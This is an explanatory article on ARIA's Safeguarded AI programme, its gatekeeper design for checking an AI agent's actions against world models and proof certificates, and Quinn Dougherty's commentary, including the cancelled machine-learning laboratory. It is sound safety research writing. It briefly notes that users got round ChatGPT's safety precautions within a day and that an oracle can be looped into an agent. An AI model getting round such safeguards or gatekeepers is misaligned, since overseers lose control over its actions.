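# Quinn Dougherty on ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme, 2024 to 2026

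## The programme and how Dougherty came to follow it, 2022 to July 2024

Safeguarded AI is a research programme that funds tools for checking an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that the UK government set up in 2023 to back research too speculative for most funders. An ARIA programme director first defines an "opportunity space", an area that looks promising and neglected, and then builds a programme within it. David "davidad" Dalrymple defined the Mathematics for Safe AI space and designed Safeguarded AI within it. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's page *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

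Quinn Dougherty has followed the programme from outside since July 2024, in a newsletter that mixes news with what Dougherty called, in the first issue, "biased and wrong takes". Dougherty is a proof engineer, who writes machine-checked proofs that software meets its specification, and works at Forall R&D, an AI security research outfit. Dougherty had earlier spent several years telling people that formal verification was the wrong tool for making AI safe.

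### Guaranteed safe AI

Safeguarded AI is one of a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI (GSAI), which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and starts from the problem that testers can miss serious failures however hard they look. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. The paper uses bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s fell down within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

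A GSAI system needs three things. The first is a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the part of the world that matters. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, so it can't cover harms outside the system, such as injuries and blackouts. The model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can put a probability on an outcome, and Knightian uncertainty, where one can't. Nobody is likely to produce a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them.

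A *safety specification* then states which outcomes in the model are acceptable, often with a limit on probability. Ideally, the wider society would settle it through collective deliberation. Finally, a *verifier* has to show that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest result is a formal proof, but "guaranteed" also covers a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right bound as computing power grows.

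Even a flawless proof of safety "relative to the world model" gives little assurance over a long horizon unless the model is extremely good. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that a policy stays safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it stays safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

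Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model that well. They argue that the guarantee can reflect the model's uncertainty. They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to plan in, and that such a world can be modelled. Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This last answer is right, but writing an assumption down only makes it easier to criticise. The answer about dangerous plans shows that some very capable system could model the world, but not that human auditors could read the resulting model.

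### How the gatekeeper works

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) turned these parts into a procedure. Dalrymple published the thesis in February 2024 and revised it after public comment. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within limits that people have agreed. One suggested test bed was balancing an electricity grid.

Grid engineers and AI models would start by writing the world model together. The AI would extract parameters from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers and draft pieces of the world model, which the engineers would question and audit. The audit matters because every later step assumes the world model is correct.

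People then agree a specification, which for the grid might limit the chance that a switching decision cuts off a hospital. Dalrymple gives a subtler example, a cap on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Applying such a rule means using the model to work out what would have happened otherwise, so the language for specifications needs more logical constructs than the language for models.

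An AI agent proposes an action and attaches a *proof certificate*, which contains enough detail for a simple program to check the proof. People can understand this program and verify it by hand. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard. A typical claim is that if condition A holds of the system at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a stated range. For example, A might be a certain level of spare generating capacity now, and B a blackout within the hour.

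Nobody needs to understand or trust the agent, because the checker refuses a certificate with a bad proof, whoever produced it. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails, control passes to a backup policy, a controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. The grid might run less efficiently for a while.

Dalrymple left open when the checking should happen. Engineers could verify a whole neural controller before deployment, or check its decisions as it runs. Checking at run time avoids working through an exponential number of cases in advance, but it requires a verifier fast enough to keep up. Dalrymple also wanted software to monitor incoming data for signs that the real grid had drifted from the model. This monitoring and the human audit are the design's protection against a wrong model, but the monitoring helps only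 with drift that the sensors detect in time.

### What Dalrymple set out to build

The thesis divides the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a particular kind of sceptic. TA1 addresses people who think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. TA2 addresses those who accept that safety can be specified but doubt that an AI held to such a specification could compete economically. TA3 addresses those who think industry would buy mainstream AI regardless. The table lists the areas in the order Dalrymple expected to open them for applications.

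| Area | Job | Whom ARIA planned to fund |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | Work out the mathematics of world models, specifications and proofs | 10 to 16 awards, up to £3.5 million in the first year |
| TA3 Applications | Build safeguarded products for particular industries | Small grants to learn what users need, then 2 to 4 full teams |
| TA2 Machine learning | Adapt frontier models to write world models, reason about them, verify plans and train controllers | One large effort in a single UK institution, £18 million |
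| TA1.2 Backend | Turn the theory into software that stores models and checks proofs | 1 or 2 software organisations, with a much larger award to follow |
| TA1.3 Human-computer interface | Let people who are not mathematicians write, question and audit models | 1 or 2 software organisations |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Give affected groups a way to settle acceptable risks and decide on deployment | 2 to 4 teams from the social sciences |

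The TA1.1 figures come from Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of the first call, and the £18 million figure comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. Applications originally came last in the order, but Dalrymple moved them up to second after feedback about whether the tools would fit real uses.

The areas also differed in how open they would be. TA1 teams would publish under permissive licences, because rival developers might one day need to check certificates from each other's systems. TA2 would work under strict security, keeping even its algorithmic ideas secret, because Dalrymple thought success there would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. This concentrated the hardest machine-learning research in one institution. The open questions at the end of the thesis include whether strong enough people for it could be found in Britain or would move there.

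Dalrymple promised a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI controller or decision aid would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The candidate domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

The larger hope was that the programme would make it rational to cooperate on safe AI. Dalrymple modelled two players who each choose between mainstream AI and AI that runs only under quantitative guarantees. The safe choice means giving up economic value for some years, until safeguarded systems end the period of acute danger. Whether both players would rationally choose it depends on how long that takes and how much the safe systems earn in the meantime. Dalrymple thought the current perception was that it would take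 30 years of research and yield 3% of the value of unconstrained AI, in which case neither player wants to cooperate. A successful programme might shift that perception to 13 years and 6%, which would make the game a "stag hunt", in which each player is content to cooperate as long as the other does.

Dalrymple's model discounts the future at 5.33% a year, so timing matters a lot. For a steady stream of value, the first 13 years hold about half of the discounted total and the first 30 about four-fifths. But the estimates of years and value are Dalrymple's judgements, and the argument depends on one good demonstration greatly changing what governments and companies expect.

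### Dougherty's change of mind

The Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple published in 2022, was a forerunner of Safeguarded AI. It sketched a system that would divide modelling, planning, checking and acting among separate components. According to a later account, Dougherty first responded with an eye-roll, on the grounds that drawing a diagram and putting formal types on it does not make AI safety verifiable. Dougherty remembers coming round within a few days.

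Dougherty soon published a much cooler assessment. In February 2023, posting as Quinn on the forum LessWrong, Dougherty wrote in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* that basing an alignment strategy (a plan for getting AI systems to pursue what people want) on formal proof was a trick that "never works". Dougherty had four years' experience with proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs, and had made four or five failed attempts to solve alignment since 2021.

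The first mistake is to worry about the gap between a specification and the program that implements it, which formal verification closes. The gap between the specification and the world does more damage, and a proof doesn't close it. In the comments under the post, Quinn wrote that formal methods "do not second guess assumptions".

The second is to let a proof settle the matter. If aliens sent a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written for the proof assistant Coq, and it ran without errors, Quinn would still treat the result as evidence to weigh. One commenter could think of no reasons for doubt except viruses, faulty transistors or a proof of the wrong statement. Quinn thought a bug in Coq or a mistake in the formalisation was more likely than a hardware fault, but cared more that nobody would have understood the proof.

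Third, the proof is not the product. A company that cares about proofs attracts staff who care about proofs and puts off those who care about users, but the AI systems that could threaten humanity will come from companies that make things people want. Quinn compared the prices of two cryptocurrencies, Ethereum, whose developers moved fast, and Cardano, whose developers used formal verification. The example is weak, and Quinn conceded in a footnote that Ethereum's head start probably explains the difference. The corollary is stronger. Proofs are slow and expensive, and a careful developer gains nothing if a careless one builds the AI first.

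The last mistake is to assume that people can write down what they care about. Quinn had spent almost a week on ways to verify what a neural network has learned, as a step towards verifying properties such as non-deception. Quinn concluded that it was hard to state such properties precisely enough for mathematicians, and harder still to state them precisely enough for computers.

Seventeen months later Dougherty started a newsletter to follow GSAI and explained the change of view in the first issue. Dougherty had earlier criticised a very strong proposal, to capture alignment in a specification and prove the implementation correct. GSAI appealed to Dougherty because its advocates had a "swiss cheese matter-of-degree mindset". In the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, each protection is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. On this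 view a proof is worth having as one more protection, even though it is imperfect.

The explanation is mostly fair to the record. The 2023 post describes the strong proposal, and in the comments Dougherty already favoured applying every available technique to the ordinary code that surrounds a neural network. But the post began by rejecting formal proof even as "a part of" a viable strategy, which is a broader rejection than Dougherty remembered in 2024. The explanation also treats GSAI as one slice among several, a milder reading than Dalrymple's own. Dalrymple argued in the thesis that existing safety techniques could not be relied on even in combination, and wanted the world to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

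The 2024 thesis answers the third of the four 2023 objections best. TA3 existed to find out whether anyone would use the tools, and frontier models would take over much of the slow and expensive proving. The thesis partly answers the second objection, because the small checker deals with invalid proofs, but somebody still has to understand the statement that a proof establishes. The other two objections, the gap between specification and world and the difficulty of specifying what matters, were left to TA1. This acknowledges both problems but does not yet solve either. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they have no easy way to formalise a rule as simple as "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot. The narrow domains of the planned demonstration mostly avoid that difficulty.

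In July 2024 Dougherty also complained that the GSAI position papers, though fine, needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each tactic would take. Dougherty thanked the non-profit Atlas Computing for working on one. Funding was short. Neel Nanda, a researcher who was then directing a grant budget on the funding site Manifund, had told Dougherty that he was pessimistic about GSAI and unlikely to fund it. ARIA was closed to applications, as its call for theorists had ended on 28 May.

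### Dougherty's interests

In that first issue, Dougherty declared a bias towards plans that use proof assistants, after a career working with them. Dougherty also had personal ties to two people who co-wrote the GSAI position paper. Steve Omohundro suggested the newsletter's name, and Ben Goldhaber reviewed the first issue.

ARIA later funded work in Dougherty's field through a separate channel. In January 2025 it invited bids for "opportunity seeds", small grants in the Mathematics for Safe AI space. Each project could receive between £10,000 and £500,000, and ARIA expected to fund about ten at first (*Opportunity Seeds*, 2025). It excluded ideas that belonged in Safeguarded AI, which had its own calls, but welcomed constructive criticism of that programme's assumptions. A seed holder is therefore not a Safeguarded AI grantee, although Dalrymple was the director responsible for both the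 seeds and the programme.

The seed closest to Dougherty is FV-Spec, a benchmark of how well AI models verify real software. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, names ARIA as the funder in *About FVSpec*. Galois researchers collected tests from open-source Python projects and translated them into specifications in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Their benchmark extends FVAPPS, an earlier one that Dougherty co-wrote. ARIA lists the project under Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn of Galois, without naming Dougherty or giving a sum. The only public figure is the ceiling of £500,000 for the whole project. The July 2024 issue came well before any of this, since ARIA planned to choose the first seeds in March 2025, but the connection is relevant to Dougherty's later comments on the agency.

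## The first grants and the mathematics of world models, 2024 to 2025

The first money from Safeguarded AI went to theorists. Dalrymple opened the TA1.1 call on 11 April 2024, planning to make 10 to 16 awards. He made 22, so the advertised £3.5 million averaged about £160,000 per project. The teams also had to work together on one dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

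| Area | Call | Advertised budget | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | 11 April to 28 May 2024 | £3.5 million | 22 |
| TA3 Applications, first phase | 7 August to 2 October 2024 | £5.4 million | 9 |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Closed 2 January 2025 | £3.4 million | 6 |
| TA1.2 Backend and TA1.3 Human-computer interface | After the TA1.4 call | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 planned |

The largest sum was for software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, the TA1.2 and TA1.3 call was for projects of 27 and 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. Dalrymple limited the first phase of TA3 to groundwork, such as collecting data and setting benchmarks.

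Topos Research UK won the theory grant that later mattered most. Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch, three young researchers at Berkeley's Topos Institute, wrote the proposal and moved to Britain to carry it out, according to the mathematician John Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025). They wanted experts, other interested parties and computers to design one auditable model of the setting in which an AI would operate. Sam Staton's group at Oxford took on imprecise probability, which bounds the chance of unsafe behaviour where nobody can justify a single figure. Amar Hadzihasanovic's team in Tallinn worked on Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that use up some things and produce others.

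Among the TA3 teams, Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Their method was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators had not adopted it because it lacked safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

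The start-up HASH worked with computer scientists at Oxford on chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains, in a project called SAILS (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used what it learned to build a library of models. It also created synthetic supply-chain data to test the models. HASH's two leaders told ARIA (2026) that it could take a while to discover that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

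Dougherty's early reporting focused on the theory. The September 2024 issue of Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI advertised two research jobs at Topos in Oxford, which Dougherty described as work on world modelling and on the foundations of what would eventually become "specification engineering".

### Joining small models into large ones

A model of a national supply chain is too big for one person to write, and the people who know the factories, lorries and pharmacies describe them in different mathematics, such as differential equations for a chemical plant and queues for a warehouse. Category theory, which studies how mathematical structures relate and compose, offers a way to join these models without making everyone use one notation. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, guessed that software built on general abstract mathematics is also more flexible and yet easier to verify. Matteo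 Capucci, one of the grant holders, replied that most of the ingredients already existed and that the novelty lay in "doing all of it at once".

The framework that Topos developed is the double operadic theory of systems. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, start from the idea that a system meets its surroundings only at an *interface*. Anyone who wants to connect two systems needs to know their interfaces and can ignore their insides. A *composition pattern* is a wiring plan. It takes systems with interfaces I₁ to Iₙ and produces one larger system with interface J. In symbols, a pattern w: I₁, …, Iₙ → J gives an operation

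S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J),

where S(I) is the set of all systems that have interface I. The larger system has an interface of its own, so it can become a part of something larger still.

An operad is a collection of such patterns, with rules for putting one inside another. "Double" refers to a second ingredient, *maps* between systems. A map might relate a detailed model to a simplified one, pick out a steady state, or provide evidence that a system never leaves a safe region. Earlier operadic theories either left maps out or allowed them only between systems with identical interfaces. Libkind and Myers also allow maps between systems with different interfaces. If the maps on the parts are compatible with the wiring, they combine into a map on the whole. An engineer could then replace a detailed warehouse model with a simpler one and know how the two versions of the whole supply chain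 relate.

Under the theory, a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. Libkind and Myers point out that one can often derive only some of a composite system's behaviour from that of its parts, and must then study the rest directly.

Petri nets are one of their main examples. A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which fire by taking tokens from some places and putting tokens in others. If the tokens are boxes of medicine, a place might be a shelf and a transition might be a sale. In a *stochastic* Petri net, transitions fire at random times, so the net assigns a probability to each possible course of events. An *open* net exposes some of its places as an interface. Gluing an exposed place of one open net to an exposed place of another joins the two nets.

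### A pharmacy and its supplier

In an invented example, a supplier's net has a transition that puts boxes on a pharmacy's shelf three days after an order. The pharmacy's net has a transition that removes one box a day with probability 0.5, when a patient asks for it. Gluing the two nets together at the shelf gives a single model. The specification is that there must be at most a 5% chance that any patient leaves without a box before the delivery.

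An AI agent manages the orders, and the gatekeeper checks each decision. The agent first proposes to reorder when two boxes are left. Two boxes run short only if a patient comes on all three days, which has probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the gatekeeper refuses. The agent then proposes to reorder at three boxes. Patients can't ask for more than three boxes in three days, so the risk is 0% and the certificate passes. Calculating the risk requires both nets, because it depends on demand from the pharmacy's net and delivery time from the supplier's.

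Then the lorry comes a day late. The three boxes now have to last four days, and they run short if a patient comes every day. The probability of that is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which is over the limit. The checker was correct that the certificate held for the model, but the model didn't account for the late delivery.

Dougherty calls this the *world-spec gap* and warned about it in the 2023 post. The pharmacy's ordering software could follow its rule perfectly and still leave patients without medicine.

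In September 2024 Dougherty drew on this gap to argue that types are not safe. A type specifies what kind of thing a piece of data is, such as a number or a date, and a type checker rejects programs that mix the kinds up. Lean's types are rich enough to state theorems, so checking a proof in Lean is also type checking. In Dougherty's view, people who equate formal verification with Lean have "staked it all on types". Prompted by a talk by a former employer, Dougherty complained that type checking covers "a pretty narrow kind of correctness". No type checker can determine whether the starting conditions loaded into a flight simulation will send the plane into a hillside. A type system can enforce who has access to which files, but it can't determine which set of permissions would make bribery more tempting.

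Dougherty expected language models to remove much of the labour of writing such proofs. The remaining errors would then be in the specification, where they are harder to catch. In the pharmacy, an AI could easily prove in Lean that three boxes are enough if delivery takes three days. Somebody would still have to check where the three-day figure came from, and whether 5% is a sensible limit for insulin as well as for hay fever tablets.

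Dougherty aimed the argument at people who expect AI-written, formally verified code to bring safety by itself, and it is strongest against them. It is weaker against Safeguarded AI, where the delivery time is part of a model that a logistics manager can read and dispute. In the same issue, Dougherty agreed with a LessWrong commenter who wanted to rename the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and to measure progress by how much the assumptions shrink.

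### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson made the more general objection that any proof would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, though nobody had a proof that the craft would land on Mars or that a transistor would not fail on the way. Dickson also thought that guarantees about physical systems would need very detailed data on starting conditions and would hold, at best, for short periods.

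Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist and later its director, replied with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows exactly what the temperature will be. Safety needs a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Such a model doesn't need complete starting data either.

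In the pharmacy, a more cautious model might allow for delivery taking either three or four days, without assigning a probability to either. The gatekeeper would then have to assume four days, so it would reject three boxes and accept four. If the modellers instead assigned a 10% probability to a late delivery, independent of demand, three boxes would pass with a risk of 0.625%, but the certificate would depend on that 10% estimate.

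Ammann's answer deals well with uncertainties the modellers have thought of, but it requires larger safety margins as they think of more. If the lorry can be up to a week late, the stock has to last ten days, and the pharmacy needs eight boxes to stay under 5%. Someone also has to judge that allowing for a week's delay is enough, which can't be proved.

Ammann also relied on monitoring and a backup policy, as Dalrymple's thesis had. In the pharmacy, the monitor would detect on the fourth morning that the lorry had not come. By then there would be a 12.5% chance that the shelf was empty, so the backup would help only if someone could bring a box the same day. Ammann described a design that partly solves this problem by letting the main controller act only while the backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a couple of steps ahead, so short guarantees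 become useful. But the design still depends on the model's prediction of whether the backup can recover.

Ammann's practical example was a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. Ammann conceded that this approximation had no certified error bound. Missing a ball also does very little harm, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but provides little evidence about whether anyone can make them sound.

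Dickson is right about the logic, and Ammann didn't dispute it. They disagree about labour. Ammann acknowledged that today's verified systems are fairly simple and take a lot of work, but was betting that frontier AI would soon make much larger models practical. HASH's 80 interviews give some idea of the work involved in a single industry. AI can speed up the mathematics, but somebody still has to collect information such as how late the lorries run.

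### Keeping track of changes

When the lorries turn out to be slow, somebody has to correct the model. In a large project, many people and AI systems would make corrections at once. Programmers handle this with version control, usually a program called Git, which compares files line by line.

On 28 May 2024, the day the TA1.1 call closed, Dougherty asked a mailing list why Git would not be enough for version controlling world models (*version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty 2024). Dougherty thought it might work with lockfiles, which record the exact version of everything a project depends on. Lynch was happy to start that way but wanted a record of changes in the model's own terms, such as a new entity or a deleted law. Dougherty replied that a modest first prototype shouldn't have to include this. Lynch warned that the problem would become a "huge albatross" for the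 programme if nobody solved it by the second or third version, and Dalrymple agreed with Lynch.

By January 2025 Dougherty was more enthusiastic. In *November December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty called a new proposal by Myers "really exciting", because Git would cause trouble once many humans and AIs were working on the same world models and specifications. Dougherty wanted tools that did not assume every file was raw text. In Myers's example, one person adds a row to the bottom of a table while another adds a column at the side. Git treats the new column as a change to every line, so it shows a conflict across the whole new row, even though the two edits conflict in only one cell.

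*Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024), Myers's post for the Topos Institute, proposes deriving the possible changes to a file from its type. For two files f and f′ of type F, the type Diff F f f′ contains all the ways to turn f into f′. A conflict is a pair of changes that lead from the same file to two different ones. A merge is a further pair that brings both to a common file, provided the two routes agree. Dougherty's summary left out this last condition, without which any conflict could be resolved by deleting everything in both files.

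Myers also sketched types that let everyone read a field but only one person change it. A regulator could keep control of the pharmacy's 5% limit while the supplier updated delivery times. But this was a research idea. Myers designed it for Narya, an experimental proof assistant that lacked a feature the scheme needs. Without it, one can't even change "true" to "false" in a file.

The research lab Ink & Switch has met the same problem in practice. In *Introducing GAIOS*, it reported that Git can damage the structure of scene files from the game engine Godot and leave projects that won't open. A bad merge that changed a safety specification unnoticed would be much worse, because a broken file is at least obvious.

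### A smaller core

In August 2025 about 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. Topos demonstrated CatColab, an editor in which several people can build a model together, much as they would write in Google Docs. Topos had started with shared editing because it was the easiest form of collaboration to build, according to the Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024). Baez followed the meeting from outside. He had chosen not to join, although some of his mathematics had inspired the Topos framework.

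Three months later, most of the theorists were no longer part of the main project. On 20 November 2025, during a 60-person meeting in Edinburgh, Baez wrote in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, on the blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had "recently" changed the plan and that all but a few teams could now do whatever they wanted. Baez did not mention this change in his August post, so Dalrymple probably made it between the two meetings. Baez was reporting from conversations and apologised in advance for errors.

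Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Under the new plan, Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory. Myers would lead the double operadic theory. Other researchers would work on example applications, including Jade Master on Petri nets. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others also had until September 2026 to write a 300-page "thesis" on how everything fits together.

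The cut was probably sensible. Dalrymple had funded more teams than planned and asked them for a single language, and 22 small grants were unlikely to produce one. But the programme now depended heavily on one framework, which Libkind and Myers had published only that year.

The tools that followed are more conventional than the early proposals. Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a shared platform for the programme's modelling and simulation tools. For version control, it uses Automerge, an existing library that merges people's edits to structured documents. This provides part of what Dougherty asked for in the newsletter, without waiting for Narya. A companion system, Keyhive, controls who can open a document.

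The lab also hosts a notebook on the programme's work. One post starts with an ordinary Petri net and adds features one at a time to make a "stochastic dynamic coloured" one. Coloured tokens carry data, such as a box's expiry date, and in a dynamic net the data can change continuously, as the temperature of a vaccine does in a lorry. In a plain net, a box that arrived on time but too warm would count as a success. Ink & Switch cites an estimate that Europe wastes €4 billion of vaccines a year through problems in cold storage and transport. Another post introduces alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which the programs are diagrams.

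The Petri net post applies the method to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. These examples show that one formalism can represent very different systems. To certify an AI controller for any of them, a team would also need a specification, a proof and good evidence that the model matches the real system.

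## The cancelled machine-learning laboratory, May to November 2025

Dalrymple always expected AI systems, rather than engineers, to write most of the models and proofs. While the TA1 theorists designed a language for this work, he planned to give one organisation £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to train AI systems to use it. He spent much of 2025 looking for that organisation, then called off the search close to the deadline.

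### What the laboratory would have done

In the first call, on 2 April 2025, Dalrymple gave AI two roles. Models at or below human level would help experts write world models and specifications. A much more capable model, too dangerous to deploy directly, would work in a sealed environment, producing solutions to particular tasks along with proof certificates. The laboratory would adapt copies of an existing frontier model to meet four objectives, shown in the table for the pharmacy example.

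| Objective | What the AI would learn to do | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| World-modelling | Turn human knowledge, with its uncertainties, into a formal model that people can audit | Draft the nets for stock and deliveries |
| Coherent reasoning | Draw correct conclusions from the model quickly | Work out the risk of running short |
| Safety verification | Show that a proposed action meets the specification | Show that an order stays under the 5% limit |
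| Policy training | Perform the task well, with guarantees over a limited period and a backup policy | Manage the orders |

Calculating the pharmacy's risk takes one multiplication, but an exact calculation for a national supply chain may be infeasible. Dalrymple suggested two ways to address this. One was amortised inference, in which a neural network does the computationally intensive learning once and then gives quick approximate answers. The other was to use a neural network to guide a conventional search algorithm towards promising cases.

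Dalrymple would accept either a proof certificate or a network's estimate of the risk as verification. Accepting an estimate is a large concession, because it becomes reliable only with enough computing power and the people who rely on it have to trust that the network used enough.

The laboratory's organisation mattered to Dalrymple as much as its research. The laboratory had to be a British non-profit, with strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. In *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA said it expected the laboratory to keep most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages for governance, security, money and staffing, and only 10 for the technical questions.

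Dalrymple split the competition into two phases because so much money would go to one winner. He warned in April that he might fund nobody. Phase 1 offered up to five teams a share of £1 million. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months to write a full proposal. On 25 June he opened Phase 2 to teams without a Phase 1 grant as well, with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

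The laboratory was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but the theorists were not due to deliver the full specification of the language until September 2026. The software built on it was due in August or September 2027, which would have left the laboratory only about four months with the finished tools.

Dougherty announced the call in the newsletter's May–June 2025 issue as a chance to start a machine-learning laboratory and "automate all the proof engineering in the new proof stack that TA1 cooks up". This summarises the verification work fairly but leaves out the governance requirements and the world-modelling, which has no proof checker to catch mistakes.

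### The comparison with Scientist AI

The same issue covered the launch of LawZero, a new organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded to pursue a plan called Scientist AI. Bengio was also Safeguarded AI's scientific director, and Phase 1 teams could discuss their proposals with him. Dougherty put the two plans in the same conceptual family because both rely heavily on probability theory and try to stop loosely specified agents from getting out of control by holding AI behind probabilistic assurances. Dougherty thought the plans differed in that Safeguarded AI emphasises a robust notion of certificate and Scientist AI does not.

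Dougherty also passed on the criticism that Scientist AI repeats the problems of "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Nick Bostrom and others had discussed these problems more than a decade earlier. A programmer can turn an oracle into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. Dougherty thought nobody could prevent this without banning loops and the commands that let one program run another.

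This criticism applies less to Safeguarded AI, because its gatekeeper is designed on the assumption that the AI is an agent and checks what that agent proposes. But Dalrymple's 2024 thesis differs more from Bengio's approach than the TA2 call does. A laboratory that relied on probability estimates instead of certificates would have met the terms of the call and been much closer to Bengio's approach.

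### How Dalrymple stopped it

Dougherty reported in October 2025 that ARIA had cancelled TA2. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, gave the fullest explanation. Dalrymple had told Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought of dropping the competition so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

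Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected at that point, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He now expected many of the skills TA2 was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

Dalrymple wanted to broaden TA1 instead. Its tools had been for checking AI that controls physical systems such as power grids, and they would now also cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and more informal knowledge. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Around this time he was also releasing most of the theory teams from their shared project, which left fewer mathematicians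 to support the broader work.

ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1, according to the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, so the cancellation did not reduce the programme's budget. The interview did not cover what happened to the money.

TA3 outlasted TA2 by a few months. In 2026, ARIA announced on the page for Dalrymple's programme that it was dropping the second round of TA3, which was to fund full products for physical industries. The existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them. TA3 was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It thought a safer alternative would come too late to keep dangerous models off the market, whereas it had cancelled TA2 because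 it thought general models would do the laboratory's work. ARIA's archive of Dalrymple's calls now lists the original TA2 as cancelled and uses the label TA2 for an applications area that replaces TA3.

### Why was this not in the original plan?

Dougherty accepted as "roughly true" ARIA's forecast that Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini would probably become good at the new language as a side effect of their ordinary development. Dougherty was surprised that Dalrymple had not allowed for this when he drew up the plan. Dalrymple had always seemed to believe in the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Someone with that view should have doubted from the start that a specialist laboratory would keep its advantage.

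Dougherty then speculated that the team might have been "spooked" by the difficulty of setting good incentives for an organisation that receives millions of pounds at its founding. But this explanation didn't satisfy Dougherty either, who thought Dalrymple should have foreseen that problem too.

The text of the calls supports Dougherty on both points. Applicants had to predict how their results would improve over two years, assuming "no slowdown" in general AI progress, and explain how they would set incentives for staff and board members. Dalrymple was therefore thinking about both problems by April 2025, and he still opened Phase 2 in June.

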